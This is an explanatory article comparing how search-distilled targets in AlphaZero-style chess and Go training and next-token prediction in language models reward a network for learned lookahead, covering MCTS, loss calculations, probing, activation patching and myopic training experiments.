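# Training on tree-search results versus next-token prediction: which rewards a neural network for looking ahead?

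## What is learned lookahead, and which kinds of training are being compared?

Learned lookahead is a computation, acquired in training, in which a neural network internally represents likely future moves or words and uses them to choose the present one. Researchers have looked for it mainly in board-game programs and language models. The best-known of these game programs are AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine based on the same design. Their networks learn to reproduce the conclusions of a separate program that has already tried out the coming moves. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and many are then trained further with rewards for correct answers. The question is which of these kinds of training rewards a network more for looking ahead.

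### Forward passes and loss

A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A forward pass is one run of that formula from input to output, without writing intermediate text or using an outside search. All of the computation in a forward pass happens in a fixed number of stages, called layers.

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens (in a language model, words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and a small sub-network then processes each token separately. In a language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the activations at the last token yield a probability for every possible next token. Leela's network, according to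 *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), has 15 layers, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and lets information pass between squares in both directions. The relevant part is its policy network, which assigns a probability to each possible move.

Training compares the network's output with a target, or label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy loss. If the target gives probability p(a) to each option a, and the network gives q(a), the loss is

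−Σ p(a) log q(a).

When the target is a single correct option, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that option. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms), so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

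### A sacrifice that pays on the third ply

A chess puzzle in the paper by Jenner and colleagues illustrates the idea. It is White's turn, and the black king is in the corner on h8. The only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, the column the king is on. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Chess programmers call a move by one player a ply. After two plies White has lost a knight, and only the checkmate on the third ply justifies the sacrifice.

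A network could arrive at the knight move without looking ahead by using a heuristic, a rule based only on the current position. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network might learn to favour from its geometry alone. For this puzzle, a heuristic might raise the probability of knight to g6 whenever the king is on h8, the escape square g8 is covered, and the rook can reach the h-file. A network with lookahead would internally represent the rook landing on h4, and that representation would raise the probability of the knight move.

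People disagree about how sharp this border is. In the comments on Jenner's (2024) blog post, which shares the paper's title, one reader argued that a network could learn the g6 rule as a "multi-move pattern", together with its exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would depend on information about h4 just as a network with lookahead would, so the paper's experiments could not distinguish the two. The reader proposed testing generalisation, since a network with lookahead should detect the blocking bishop even if no training game had contained one. Jenner replied that patterns and lookahead form a spectrum. A rule tied to particular squares can widen to the mirror-image position, then to all rook mates, then to mates in general, and Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The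 spectrum seems the better description, but the reader's test is still useful because it can measure how far along the spectrum a network is. Narrow patterns also matter because, where they earn the same reward with fewer resources, training does little to favour anything more general.

Tree search is a program outside the network that tries out sequences of moves and compares where they lead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero's search went through about 80,000 chess positions per second and relied on the network to assess them. A forward pass processes a single position. Yet Leela's policy network, with one forward pass per move and no search, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. This is a good part of why people suspected that the network contained more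 than simple rules.

A network might in principle carry out a full search within one forward pass by comparing several branches, but lookahead requires less than that. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela represents the single best line of play. In the post, Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares lines, but notes that it could instead follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a generally safe move. Learned lookahead includes this simpler procedure.

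Written reasoning is different again, because no single forward pass has to work out the whole line of moves. A language model can write "knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4 is mate" before it gives its answer. Producing this text, called the chain of thought, spreads the work over many passes, each of which can use the text from earlier ones.

### The labels that each kind of training attaches

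AlphaZero's network outputs move probabilities **p** and a predicted result v, and Silver and colleagues train it on the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual result z of the game, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the cross-entropy between the network's move probabilities and **π**, a search-distilled target computed from how often a tree search tried each move. For the g6 puzzle, this label would put nearly all the probability on the knight move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the search from Leela's training procedure on 23,601 puzzles that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria, and on average 95.3% of its trials went to the winning move. The rook's move to h4 is not in such a label, but the label would be quite different if the rook could not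 get there.

DeepMind's researchers call their whole procedure reinforcement learning, which can mislead because the game's result trains the value estimate v, while the move probabilities are trained to match the search. Leela's developers trained the network used in these studies on an earlier model's searches rather than its own.

In next-token prediction, the label is the token that comes next in an existing text. Suppose the training set includes a written record of the puzzle's game. The label then puts 100% of the weight on the move White played, whether that was the sacrifice, knight to g6, or an inferior move. If the record continues with the pawn capture and the rook move, those become the labels for later predictions. The model makes each later prediction given the earlier moves from the record, which is called teacher forcing.

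In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model makes a whole attempt and only the final result earns a reward, so the knight move gets no label of its own. Sandmann and colleagues describe the version common in language models. For each problem, the model writes several complete chains of thought and a checker looks at the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. It would reinforce every token in a chain that ends in "knight to g6", including any irrelevant remarks.

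### How much lookahead is worth

To say that a kind of training "rewards lookahead" is vague until one specifies a quantity. Let p be the target on some training example, q1 the prediction of a network that cannot look ahead, and q2 the prediction of one that can. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

is the extra loss that comes from predicting q when the target is p. It is zero when the two agree, and it becomes large when q gives very little probability to something that p makes likely. Cross-entropy is this divergence plus a quantity that depends on the target alone, and which no predictor can reduce. The fall in loss due to lookahead is therefore

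available gain = average over training examples of [ KL(p‖q1) − KL(p‖q2) ].

In an invented example, the search gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.95, the network without lookahead gives it 0.05, and the network with lookahead gives it 0.85. Both networks divide the remaining probability among the other moves in the same proportions as the target. Their divergences from the target are then about 2.65 and 0.05 nats, so lookahead saves 2.6 nats, a large gain on this position. But training averages the gain over all positions. If one training position in a hundred is like this and lookahead makes no difference in the rest, the average gain is only 0.026 nats. Positions that demand lookahead may well be rare. Even from 900,000 puzzles, which are tactical by design, Jenner and colleagues kept only about 22,500, mainly because a smaller and weaker network could already solve so many of the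 others.

The same formula covers next-token prediction, where the target puts all its weight on one token x and the term in brackets reduces to log q2(x) − log q1(x). Reinforcement learning on outcomes has no target distribution, so the available gain is the difference in expected reward between a model that looks ahead and one that does not. This gain is in a different unit, so we cannot tell directly whether 0.026 nats is a stronger incentive than two more correct answers in a hundred.

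Even if lookahead would lower the loss a lot, a network may not learn it, because gradient descent also has to find the computation. This is the problem of discovery. Gradient descent makes small changes that each lower the loss, and a partly formed mechanism (one that represents the rook on h4, say, but does not connect it to the knight move) may not lower the loss at all. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, offer a similar explanation for why planning is scarce in the language models they examined. A model must learn to represent a word it will produce later, and then learn separately, for each kind of context, how to prepare for that word.

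A network can also get the same gain from a simpler substitute for lookahead, such as a memorised pattern or, when the training allows it, written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their loss, and that a small model may learn to plan for one task but not another because the first counts for more in the loss. Their experiments did not test these hypotheses directly. If the hypotheses are right, a network's lack of lookahead is weak evidence about what its training rewarded, because training may have failed to find lookahead or may have found a substitute first.

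### What counts as evidence

The weakest evidence of lookahead is that future moves or words can be decoded from a network's activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations, such as the destination square of the third ply. A sensible control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, since a flexible enough probe can compute some of the answer itself. *ParaScopes* (2025) uses decodability as its test of planning and reports that activations in small language models hold information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text.

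Decoding alone does not show planning, however. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, yet the task requires no plan. A probe may also pick up information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with a storytelling task in which the model had to introduce a new animal in its next sentence. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals was coming (for Llama-3 8B it scored 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect). They then replaced all the activations at that token with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually still appeared. Information at other tokens may have preserved the choice, so this does not rule out a plan elsewhere, but it does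 show that the probe's success was weak evidence of planning.

The replacement in that experiment is an example of activation patching, which provides the second grade of evidence, that changing the representation changes the output. In chess, researchers run the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, with a piece added or removed, then copy a single activation from the altered run into the original one. If the probability of knight to g6 falls sharply, the output depended on that activation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, call information "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode it and "causally active" if replacing it redirects the text. In their tests on rhyming verse, planning-compatible information was far more common than causally active information.

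For language models there is a third, stricter grade, because a representation can cause a later word without affecting the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", another example from Hanna and Ameisen, a model may represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the coming noun determines whether the model should write "a" or "an", so a representation of "accountant" can also affect the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen require both the effect on the later word and the effect on what comes before it, which they call forward and backward planning.

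Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a comparable standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Suppressing the representation of the future token must remove that token from the text and also change the next token and at least one token in between. They leave a case undecided if the future token already occurs in the prompt or if the intervention makes the output nonsensical. Their standard is looser in one respect, since the words in between need only change. Hanna and Ameisen also require those words to suit the planned one. In rhyming couplets, they found interventions that altered the rest of the line without making it fit the new rhyme any better.

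In chess the second and third grades largely coincide. The policy network outputs only the present move, so if changing its representation of the third ply changes the output, a future move has influenced the present choice. It is hard to show that the activation represents a future move. Activations at h4 might encode only that the square is free and unguarded, as the reader of Jenner's post objected, and patching alone cannot rule that out.

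## How do targets made by tree search reward a network for looking ahead?

AlphaZero's policy network learns from a search that it guides itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes this training loop for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and DeepMind later applied it to chess and shogi with few changes. How much the loop rewards lookahead depends on how far the search improves on the network's first guess and how much of that improvement a single forward pass can reproduce.

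### How a first guess becomes a label

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible continuations one trial at a time. For each move a in a position s, the program keeps three numbers. P(s,a), the prior, is the probability the policy network gives the move. N(s,a) is the number of trials that have gone through the move. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those trials reached, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

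A trial starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and at each step follows the move with the highest score on a formula that programmers call PUCT:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The first term favours moves that have worked out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. As the search tries a move more often, the move's second term shrinks and its results outweigh its prior. When the trial reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network runs once on that position to produce priors for its moves and a value estimate v. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the value instead. The program then backs the value up along the path, adding one to each N and averaging the value into each Q.

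In an invented version of the knight sacrifice described earlier, the network gives the sacrifice a prior of 5%, a quiet move 60% and all other moves together 35%. The constant c is 1. Of the first 56 trials, 40 went to the quiet move, with an average value of 0.25, and 16 went to the other moves. The quiet move now scores 0.25 + 0.60 × 7.5/41, or about 0.36. The untried sacrifice has a Q of zero and scores 0.05 × 7.5, or about 0.37, so it gets the next trial. If the network's estimate of the resulting position is favourable, say 0.4, more trials follow. They soon reach the pawn capture and then the checkmate, which counts as +1. The sacrifice's average climbs towards 1, so it gets nearly all the remaining trials.

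AlphaZero ran 800 trials per move during training. The counts at the root then become the target:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how sharp the target is. At τ = 1, each move's target probability is its share of the trials. When τ is near zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most-tried move. If 744 of the 800 trials go to the sacrifice, 40 to the quiet move and 16 to the rest, the target at τ = 1 is 93%, 5% and 2%.

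The quality of this label depends on the search, which in turn relies on the network. If the network had valued the position after the sacrifice at −0.3, the search would not have tried the sacrifice a second time until about trial 550. If that trial had returned an equally low value, the search would have ended before a third. The target would then have given the winning move 0.25%, and training would have pushed the network further away from it. To make such oversights rarer, the program mixes random noise into the network's priors at the root. AlphaGo Zero uses one part noise to three parts prior, so a move with a prior of 5% that draws 40% of the noise starts with about 14%.

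The program plays a whole game against itself, searching from each position and picking a move according to the search's probabilities. Each position goes into the training data with its target π and the game's result. Gradient descent fits the network to the target and the result, using cross-entropy for the moves, and the updated network guides the next searches. AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only if the new one won more than 55% of its test games against the old one. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually over 44 million games of chess.

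### Search as policy improvement

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same scheme independently and called it Expert Iteration. An expert, usually a tree search, works out strong moves in particular positions. An apprentice, usually a neural network, learns to imitate the expert and generalises its choices to new positions. The better apprentice then makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. The pace of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice can match the expert.

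The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues similarly calls the search a "policy improvement operator". The search turns the network's move probabilities into better ones, which training then projects back into the network by adjusting its weights to match the search's policy as closely as training can. The resulting network may or may not use lookahead to produce that match.

Anthony and colleagues' experiments with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, show why it helps to use the whole distribution as the target. They trained one network on only the move the search chose and another on the share of trials the search gave each move. Both failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) The shares show which mistakes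 matter. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its trials between them, so a network is penalized little for confusing them. It is penalized much more for missing a sacrifice that is the only winning move, since nearly all the trials go to that move.

It is not obvious why shares of trials should make a good policy in the first place. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution of an explicit optimisation problem. Write π_θ for the network's probabilities and q(a) for the value that the search has found for move a. Among all probability distributions y, the search approximately picks the one that maximises

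Σ_a q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(π_θ‖y), where λ = c · √N / (|A| + N),

N is the total number of trials and |A| the number of legal moves. The first term favours moves of high value, and the second is a penalty for departing from the network's own policy. Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the network's habits. The exact solution is

π̄(a) = λ · π_θ(a) / (α − q(a)),

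with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the invented example, with 30 legal moves, λ is about 0.034 after 800 trials. If the search values the sacrifice at 0.98, the quiet move at 0.25 and the rest at 0.10, the formula gives about 96%, 3% and 1%, which is close to the counted shares.

The formula also shows fairly precisely how the target depends on lookahead. If the search finds every move equally good, the solution is π_θ itself, so the network has nothing to learn. The ideal target differs most from π_θ when the search finds that a move that the network had given a low probability is much better than the rest.

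Real visit counts fall short of this ideal when the search runs few trials. Grill and colleagues show that, if π̄ stays constant during the search, no move's share of visits differs from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). For 30 moves, that bound is 0.035 after 800 trials but 0.36 after 50, and in the example a search of 50 trials would have ended before trying the sacrifice. They also built a variant of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, especially with small search budgets. Training on search results therefore rewards a network for looking ahead only as well as the search did.

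### What a missed sacrifice costs

The invented numbers also give the size of the reward. The network's loss on this position is

−(0.93 log 0.05 + 0.05 log 0.60 + 0.02 log 0.35) ≈ 2.83 nats.

A network that matched the target exactly would still have a loss of about 0.30 nats, because the target is spread over several moves. The network can therefore reduce its loss on this position by at most about 2.54 nats (the rounded figures would give 2.53). If one training position in twenty is like this and the network already matches the target on all the others, the average possible reduction across all positions is about 0.13 nats.

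Although the average is only 0.13, gradient descent adjusts the network more for some positions than for others. The network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a function called softmax. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a move's score is the network's probability for that move minus the target's. Here that is 0.05 − 0.93 = −0.88 for the sacrifice, which pushes its score up strongly, and +0.55 for the quiet move, which pushes its score down. The slopes are near zero in positions where the search confirmed the network's guess, so the training signal is concentrated in positions where searching ahead changed the probabilities.

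The value estimate's squared error, (z − v)², also rewards looking ahead. Suppose White finds the sacrifice and wins, so z is 1. A network that estimates only a slight advantage, with v at 0.25, has a squared error of 0.56, while one that detects the coming mate and puts v at 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025. The move probabilities and the value come from one shared network, so they can draw on the same internal computation. The AlphaGo Zero team compared a shared network with two separate ones on the same games. Sharing slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction but made the full program about 600 Elo points stronger. The team attributes this partly to efficiency, but mainly to the common representation that serves both purposes.

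### Why the reward does not run out

Training on a fixed set of labels has diminishing returns, because the gap between the network's predictions and the labels closes as it learns. In self-play, the labels improve along with the network. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as becoming its own teacher. A better policy network directs trials to better moves, and better value estimates make each trial more informative, so the same number of trials produces a stronger target.

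In Hex, when Anthony and colleagues used their trained network to guide the search, it beat the unguided search in 97% of games, while doubling the number of trials in the unguided search won only 56%. Later in training, apprentices playing without any search comfortably outperformed earlier experts. The network could now choose moves without search that had once required it, and the current search was finding tactics further ahead.

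Human moves give a fixed target. The AlphaGo Zero team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of human Go games, with all the weight on the move the human chose. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network of the same size (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This shows that imitating people and choosing good moves are different skills, and only choosing good moves depends directly on what will happen later in the game. The comparison does not measure lookahead inside the network, because both players used search in these games.

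Self-play may also supply a curriculum. A game that ends in checkmate passes through a mate in three, then a mate in two, then a mate in one, and each of these positions enters the training data with its own label. Even a brief search finds the mate in one, and a network can learn to recognise it from the board. The network then gives the mating move a high prior and the mate-in-one position a high value. A search that starts two plies earlier now needs only a few trials to see that the line wins, so the label for that earlier position improves. The network can also reuse the circuit that detects "rook to h4 is mate" in a circuit that detects "knight to g6 works because rook to h4 is mate". Gradient descent would then have to add only one step at a time, which makes lookahead easier to learn.

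This account is plausible, but it is an inference from how the data arise, and the AlphaZero papers do not test it. It fits AlphaGo Zero's early self-play games, which show a greedy focus on capturing stones, much like a human beginner's, with subtler ideas coming later. But AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games, except in a random tenth of them, so many games would have stopped before the last and easiest steps. Artificial tasks such as finding paths in graphs, where researchers control the distances, make it easier to test whether such a curriculum matters.

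AlphaZero's policy loss also rewards the network for looking ahead because it counts mistakes that the search can correct in actual play. Sandmann and colleagues found, for example, that the complete Leela engine, given enough search, plays the winning moves that its policy network misses. The loss compares the output of one forward pass with the result of 800 trials and penalises the network for the whole difference, including tactics that a few trials would have caught. This trains the network to find tactics itself rather than leave them to the search and specialise in general judgement. The older type of chess engine does divide the work that way. In the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played, the evaluation formula was reliable only in quiet positions, and a special search first played out pending captures and checks.

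### How much can patterns absorb?

These targets reward a network for giving the answers that a search would give. The case that they reward it for reaching those answers by looking ahead is weaker. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail that a finished search can pass on: the chosen move, the relative support for each legal move, and the continuations that justify the choice. AlphaZero's policy target stops at the second level, so a network that outputs the right percentages does equally well however it computes them.

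Anthony and colleagues assumed that the network would work something like fast, automatic human intuition, choosing moves "with no lookahead" while the tree search did the slow reasoning. Their results lend this some support. Their first expert was a plain search of 10,000 trials per move, and after training on its choices, a network with 13 convolutional layers won 87 of 162 games against it. The network cannot have re-run 10,000 trials, each dependent on those before it, in so few layers, so it must have used a shortcut. That shortcut could still include following one good line of play for a few moves.

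The shape of the loss favours crude patterns at first. Suppose that, in the invented position, the network uses the simple rule for this sacrifice described earlier, and the rule raises the move's probability from 5% to 50%. The loss on this position drops from 2.83 to about 0.74. The network has gained 2.1 of the available 2.54 nats without representing a single future move, which leaves only 0.44 to gain from working out the line. If one position in twenty is like this, working out the line lowers the average loss over all positions by 0.02 nats, instead of the 0.13 it would without the rule.

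The rule will be wrong in exceptional positions, such as the one with the blocking bishop. There, raising the sacrifice's probability to 50% increases the loss by roughly 0.6 nats. But the rule lowers the loss by 2.1 nats when it is right, so it lowers the average loss even if it is right only one time in four. Early in training, when the network has few such rules, gradient descent will probably add more of them rather than develop something more elaborate.

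The network may gain more from lookahead later in training. Once it has learned the easy patterns, the remaining loss comes from positions that look alike but have different answers, such as the sacrifice with and without the blocking bishop. The network can learn these as exceptions, but each new exception covers fewer positions than the last and so reduces the loss by less. A computation that follows the line and checks whether the rook's path is clear would handle many exceptions at once. This shift should occur in a network with limited capacity, as long as the data contain enough near-identical positions that learning the exceptions separately would use up much of that capacity. Self-play probably helps, since the search keeps testing the patterns the network relies on and changes the label wherever one fails.

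The figure of one in twenty is only a guess at how often such positions occur. In many positions, several moves are about equally good, or the best move is an obvious recapture. The Hex networks disagreed with the search's first choice nearly half the time, yet the one trained on shares of trials became as strong as the search, so many of those disagreements must have been over moves of similar strength. A good part of the loss that remains in a trained policy network may come from which of two equal moves the search happened to try more often, and lookahead would do little to reduce it.

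Some knowledge about the distant future does not require lookahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report from the team behind Leela, includes a position in which Black can draw by setting up a fortress, a formation the stronger side can never break down. Leela's network finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as drawn. Following lines move by move is a poor way to reach this evaluation because the lines never end, and recognising the formation takes much less computation.

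A network may also have too few layers to look ahead, even where doing so would reduce its loss. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 layers in its main stack, and each passed information only between neighbouring points of the board. Information needs 18 such layers to cross a 19×19 board, and some Go tactics span that distance. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally through a series of forced moves, and success depends on whether a distant stone stands in the path. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, which surprised its designers. The network's depth may not be the whole explanation, since the search also has to follow a ladder to its end before the target can reflect it. In general, though, once the search looks further ahead than the layers allow, a stronger target no longer helps and adds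 loss that no change in the weights can remove.

### Raw networks against full systems

None of the main systems plays as well without search as with it, so their networks have not learned everything they could from search. In the AlphaGo Zero team's tournament, the raw network played its most probable move without searching and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The full program reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The gap is large, but those searches were also longer than the 0.4-second searches that produced the training targets. Even so, the raw network came close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors.

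*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for chess, using 400 trials per move and 10,000 puzzles in which the program has to find the entire solution. The chess ratings below come from the paper's own tournament and are not comparable with the Go ratings.

| System | Elo, policy network alone | Elo with search | Puzzles, policy network alone | Puzzles with search |
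|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | – | – |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

Ruoss and colleagues also had each program play by its value estimates alone, trying every legal move and choosing the one that led to the position with the highest estimate. This one-ply search outside the network raised AlphaZero's puzzle score from 56.1% to 82.0% and Leela's from 88.6% to 95.9%. The same networks could therefore solve many of the puzzles their policies missed by evaluating positions one move ahead, which suggests that depth was not the only obstacle and that training could have improved the policies further.

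Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested how far more training can replace search by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes and varying the amount of search they used in play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a tree with a single node, where the network plays without search. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search during play has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve the network on all positions.

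Extra training may have taught the networks to recognize patterns or to look ahead, and the exchange rate between training and search fits both explanations equally well. Playing strength alone can't show what they learned. Jones's largest networks had only eight layers, which severely limits their ability to follow long lines of play, but Hex on a small board may not require it.

Later work has mostly extended the result rather than explained it. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similarly regular gains from computation in Connect Four and Pentago. In chess, networks playing without search have improved a great deal. Leela's policy network alone is now within 200 points of AlphaZero with 400 trials of search, as the table shows. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on 15 billion move evaluations from Stockfish 16, a conventional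 search engine. Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in blitz games against people on Lichess without any search. It also solved 95.4% of the puzzles, while a version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9%, so making the model thirty times larger removed more than half of the errors. Stockfish itself solved 99.8%, and in their tournament it finished about 400 points ahead of the best of these networks.

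Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data, so the models cannot have memorised most of the answers. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation algorithm can be distilled into a transformer, but this conclusion is only about the transformer's outputs. A network that had learned very many general patterns would get similar scores to one that follows lines of play, so researchers would have to examine the activations to tell them apart.

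## How does predicting human text reward a model for looking ahead?

A model can predict most words in human text fairly well from the words before them. Looking ahead lowers the loss on a token only when something later in the text constrains that token. In the earlier example, "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the article is "an" because the noun is "accountant".

### What a later word is worth

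Suppose a model without lookahead uses only the fact that "an" is rarer than "a" and gives "an" a probability of 0.20, while a model that predicts the upcoming noun gives it 0.95. When the next word is "an", lookahead lowers the loss by log(0.95/0.20), or about 1.56 nats. If lookahead gives this gain on one token in 2,000 and none on the rest, the average gain is under 0.001 nats per token.

In the invented chess example, the reward for lookahead was 0.13 nats per position, or 0.02 for a network that already had a simple rule for the sacrifice. By these figures, the chess labels reward lookahead far more than text does, but nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed frequencies, which were one position in twenty for chess and one token in 2,000 for text.

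The comparison also leaves out the amount of training. Ten trillion tokens of a language model's training text would contain about five billion such articles. AlphaZero's 44 million games, at an assumed 100 positions each, would contain about 220 million positions where the sacrifice matters. The effects of a weak but consistent training signal can add up over billions of examples.

What the model has already learned matters too, as it does in chess. Once a larger model has made the easier gains from grammar, common phrases and facts, a skill that lowers the loss by 0.001 nats may offer one of the largest gains left. Michaud and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea to explain why loss falls with scale, suggesting that models learn increasingly rare skills as they get more parameters and training.

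Words other than articles can also depend on what follows. A program often starts by importing a library that it first uses fifty lines later, and a writer who begins with "There are three reasons" has to give three. Counting all such cases would raise the figure of one in 2,000, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Usually a model can't be sure of the later word. If an article comes next, the best probability for "an" is the total probability of all the words that would take it:

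P(an) = Σ P(w), summed over every possible next word w that begins with a vowel sound.

If 70% of writers would finish the sentence with "accountant" and the rest with "bookkeeper" or "clerk", the best probability to assign to "an" is 0.70. Compared with always guessing 0.20, this lowers the average loss by 0.58 nats, about a third of the earlier figure. A model could also learn this probability directly, by associating financial records with the word "an", without representing any noun.

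### Preparing for later tokens

Training also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens but not the next one. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses at every position, and the model can use activations from earlier positions when it makes later predictions. If the activations at "records" make "accountant" easier to predict three tokens later, gradient descent strengthens the computation that produced them, even if they don't help predict "is", the next token.

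Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote this out by treating the weights at each position as a separate copy. If θ_i is the copy at position i and ℓ_j is the loss at position j, the gradient is

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, and the terms with j > i train earlier positions to help later ones.

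Earlier researchers had found that probes could predict future tokens from a model's activations, and Wu and colleagues set out two possible reasons. On the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes information at one token because it will be useful at later tokens, even if it is irrelevant to the present prediction. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. For example, if the model works out at "records" that the sentence is about finance, it can use that again when it reaches the noun.

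To separate the two, Wu and colleagues invented myopic training, which deletes the terms with j > i. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their losses no longer train earlier positions to make those activations useful to them. Wu and colleagues call the increase in loss over normal training the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much pre-caching helps.

They first tested this on an artificial task that makes pre-caching useful. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch comes on. Normally trained models did this, and their error was close to zero. Myopic models did little better than always answering zero.

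The normally trained models pre-cached even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Gradient descent therefore found a computation that is wasted about nine times in ten, which suggests that it can learn lookahead even when lookahead is rarely useful. But natural text offers many more competing ways to reduce the loss than this task did.

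On ordinary web text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the reduction in loss that context provides. They also trained a myopic model that read its earlier activations from the finished normal model, so its own computation could go entirely toward predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raises the normal model's next-token loss by only about 0.02 nats.

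The gap was larger in arithmetic. After training on multiplication, the normal GPT-2 got 99% of four-digit by eight-digit products right, while the myopic version got 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the normal model and hurt the myopic one. Wu and colleagues think the normal model used the extra positions for intermediate work, since predicting a padding zero takes almost no computation.

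For text, the myopia gap also grew with model size. Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened steadily from 70 million upwards. To save computation, they started from normally trained models and continued with either normal or myopic training. The gap therefore partly reflects what the models lost when training stopped rewarding pre-caching, which may differ from what a model trained myopically from the start would lack. In the one Pythia model where they tracked the gradient over training, the terms for the immediate token were always larger than those for future tokens.

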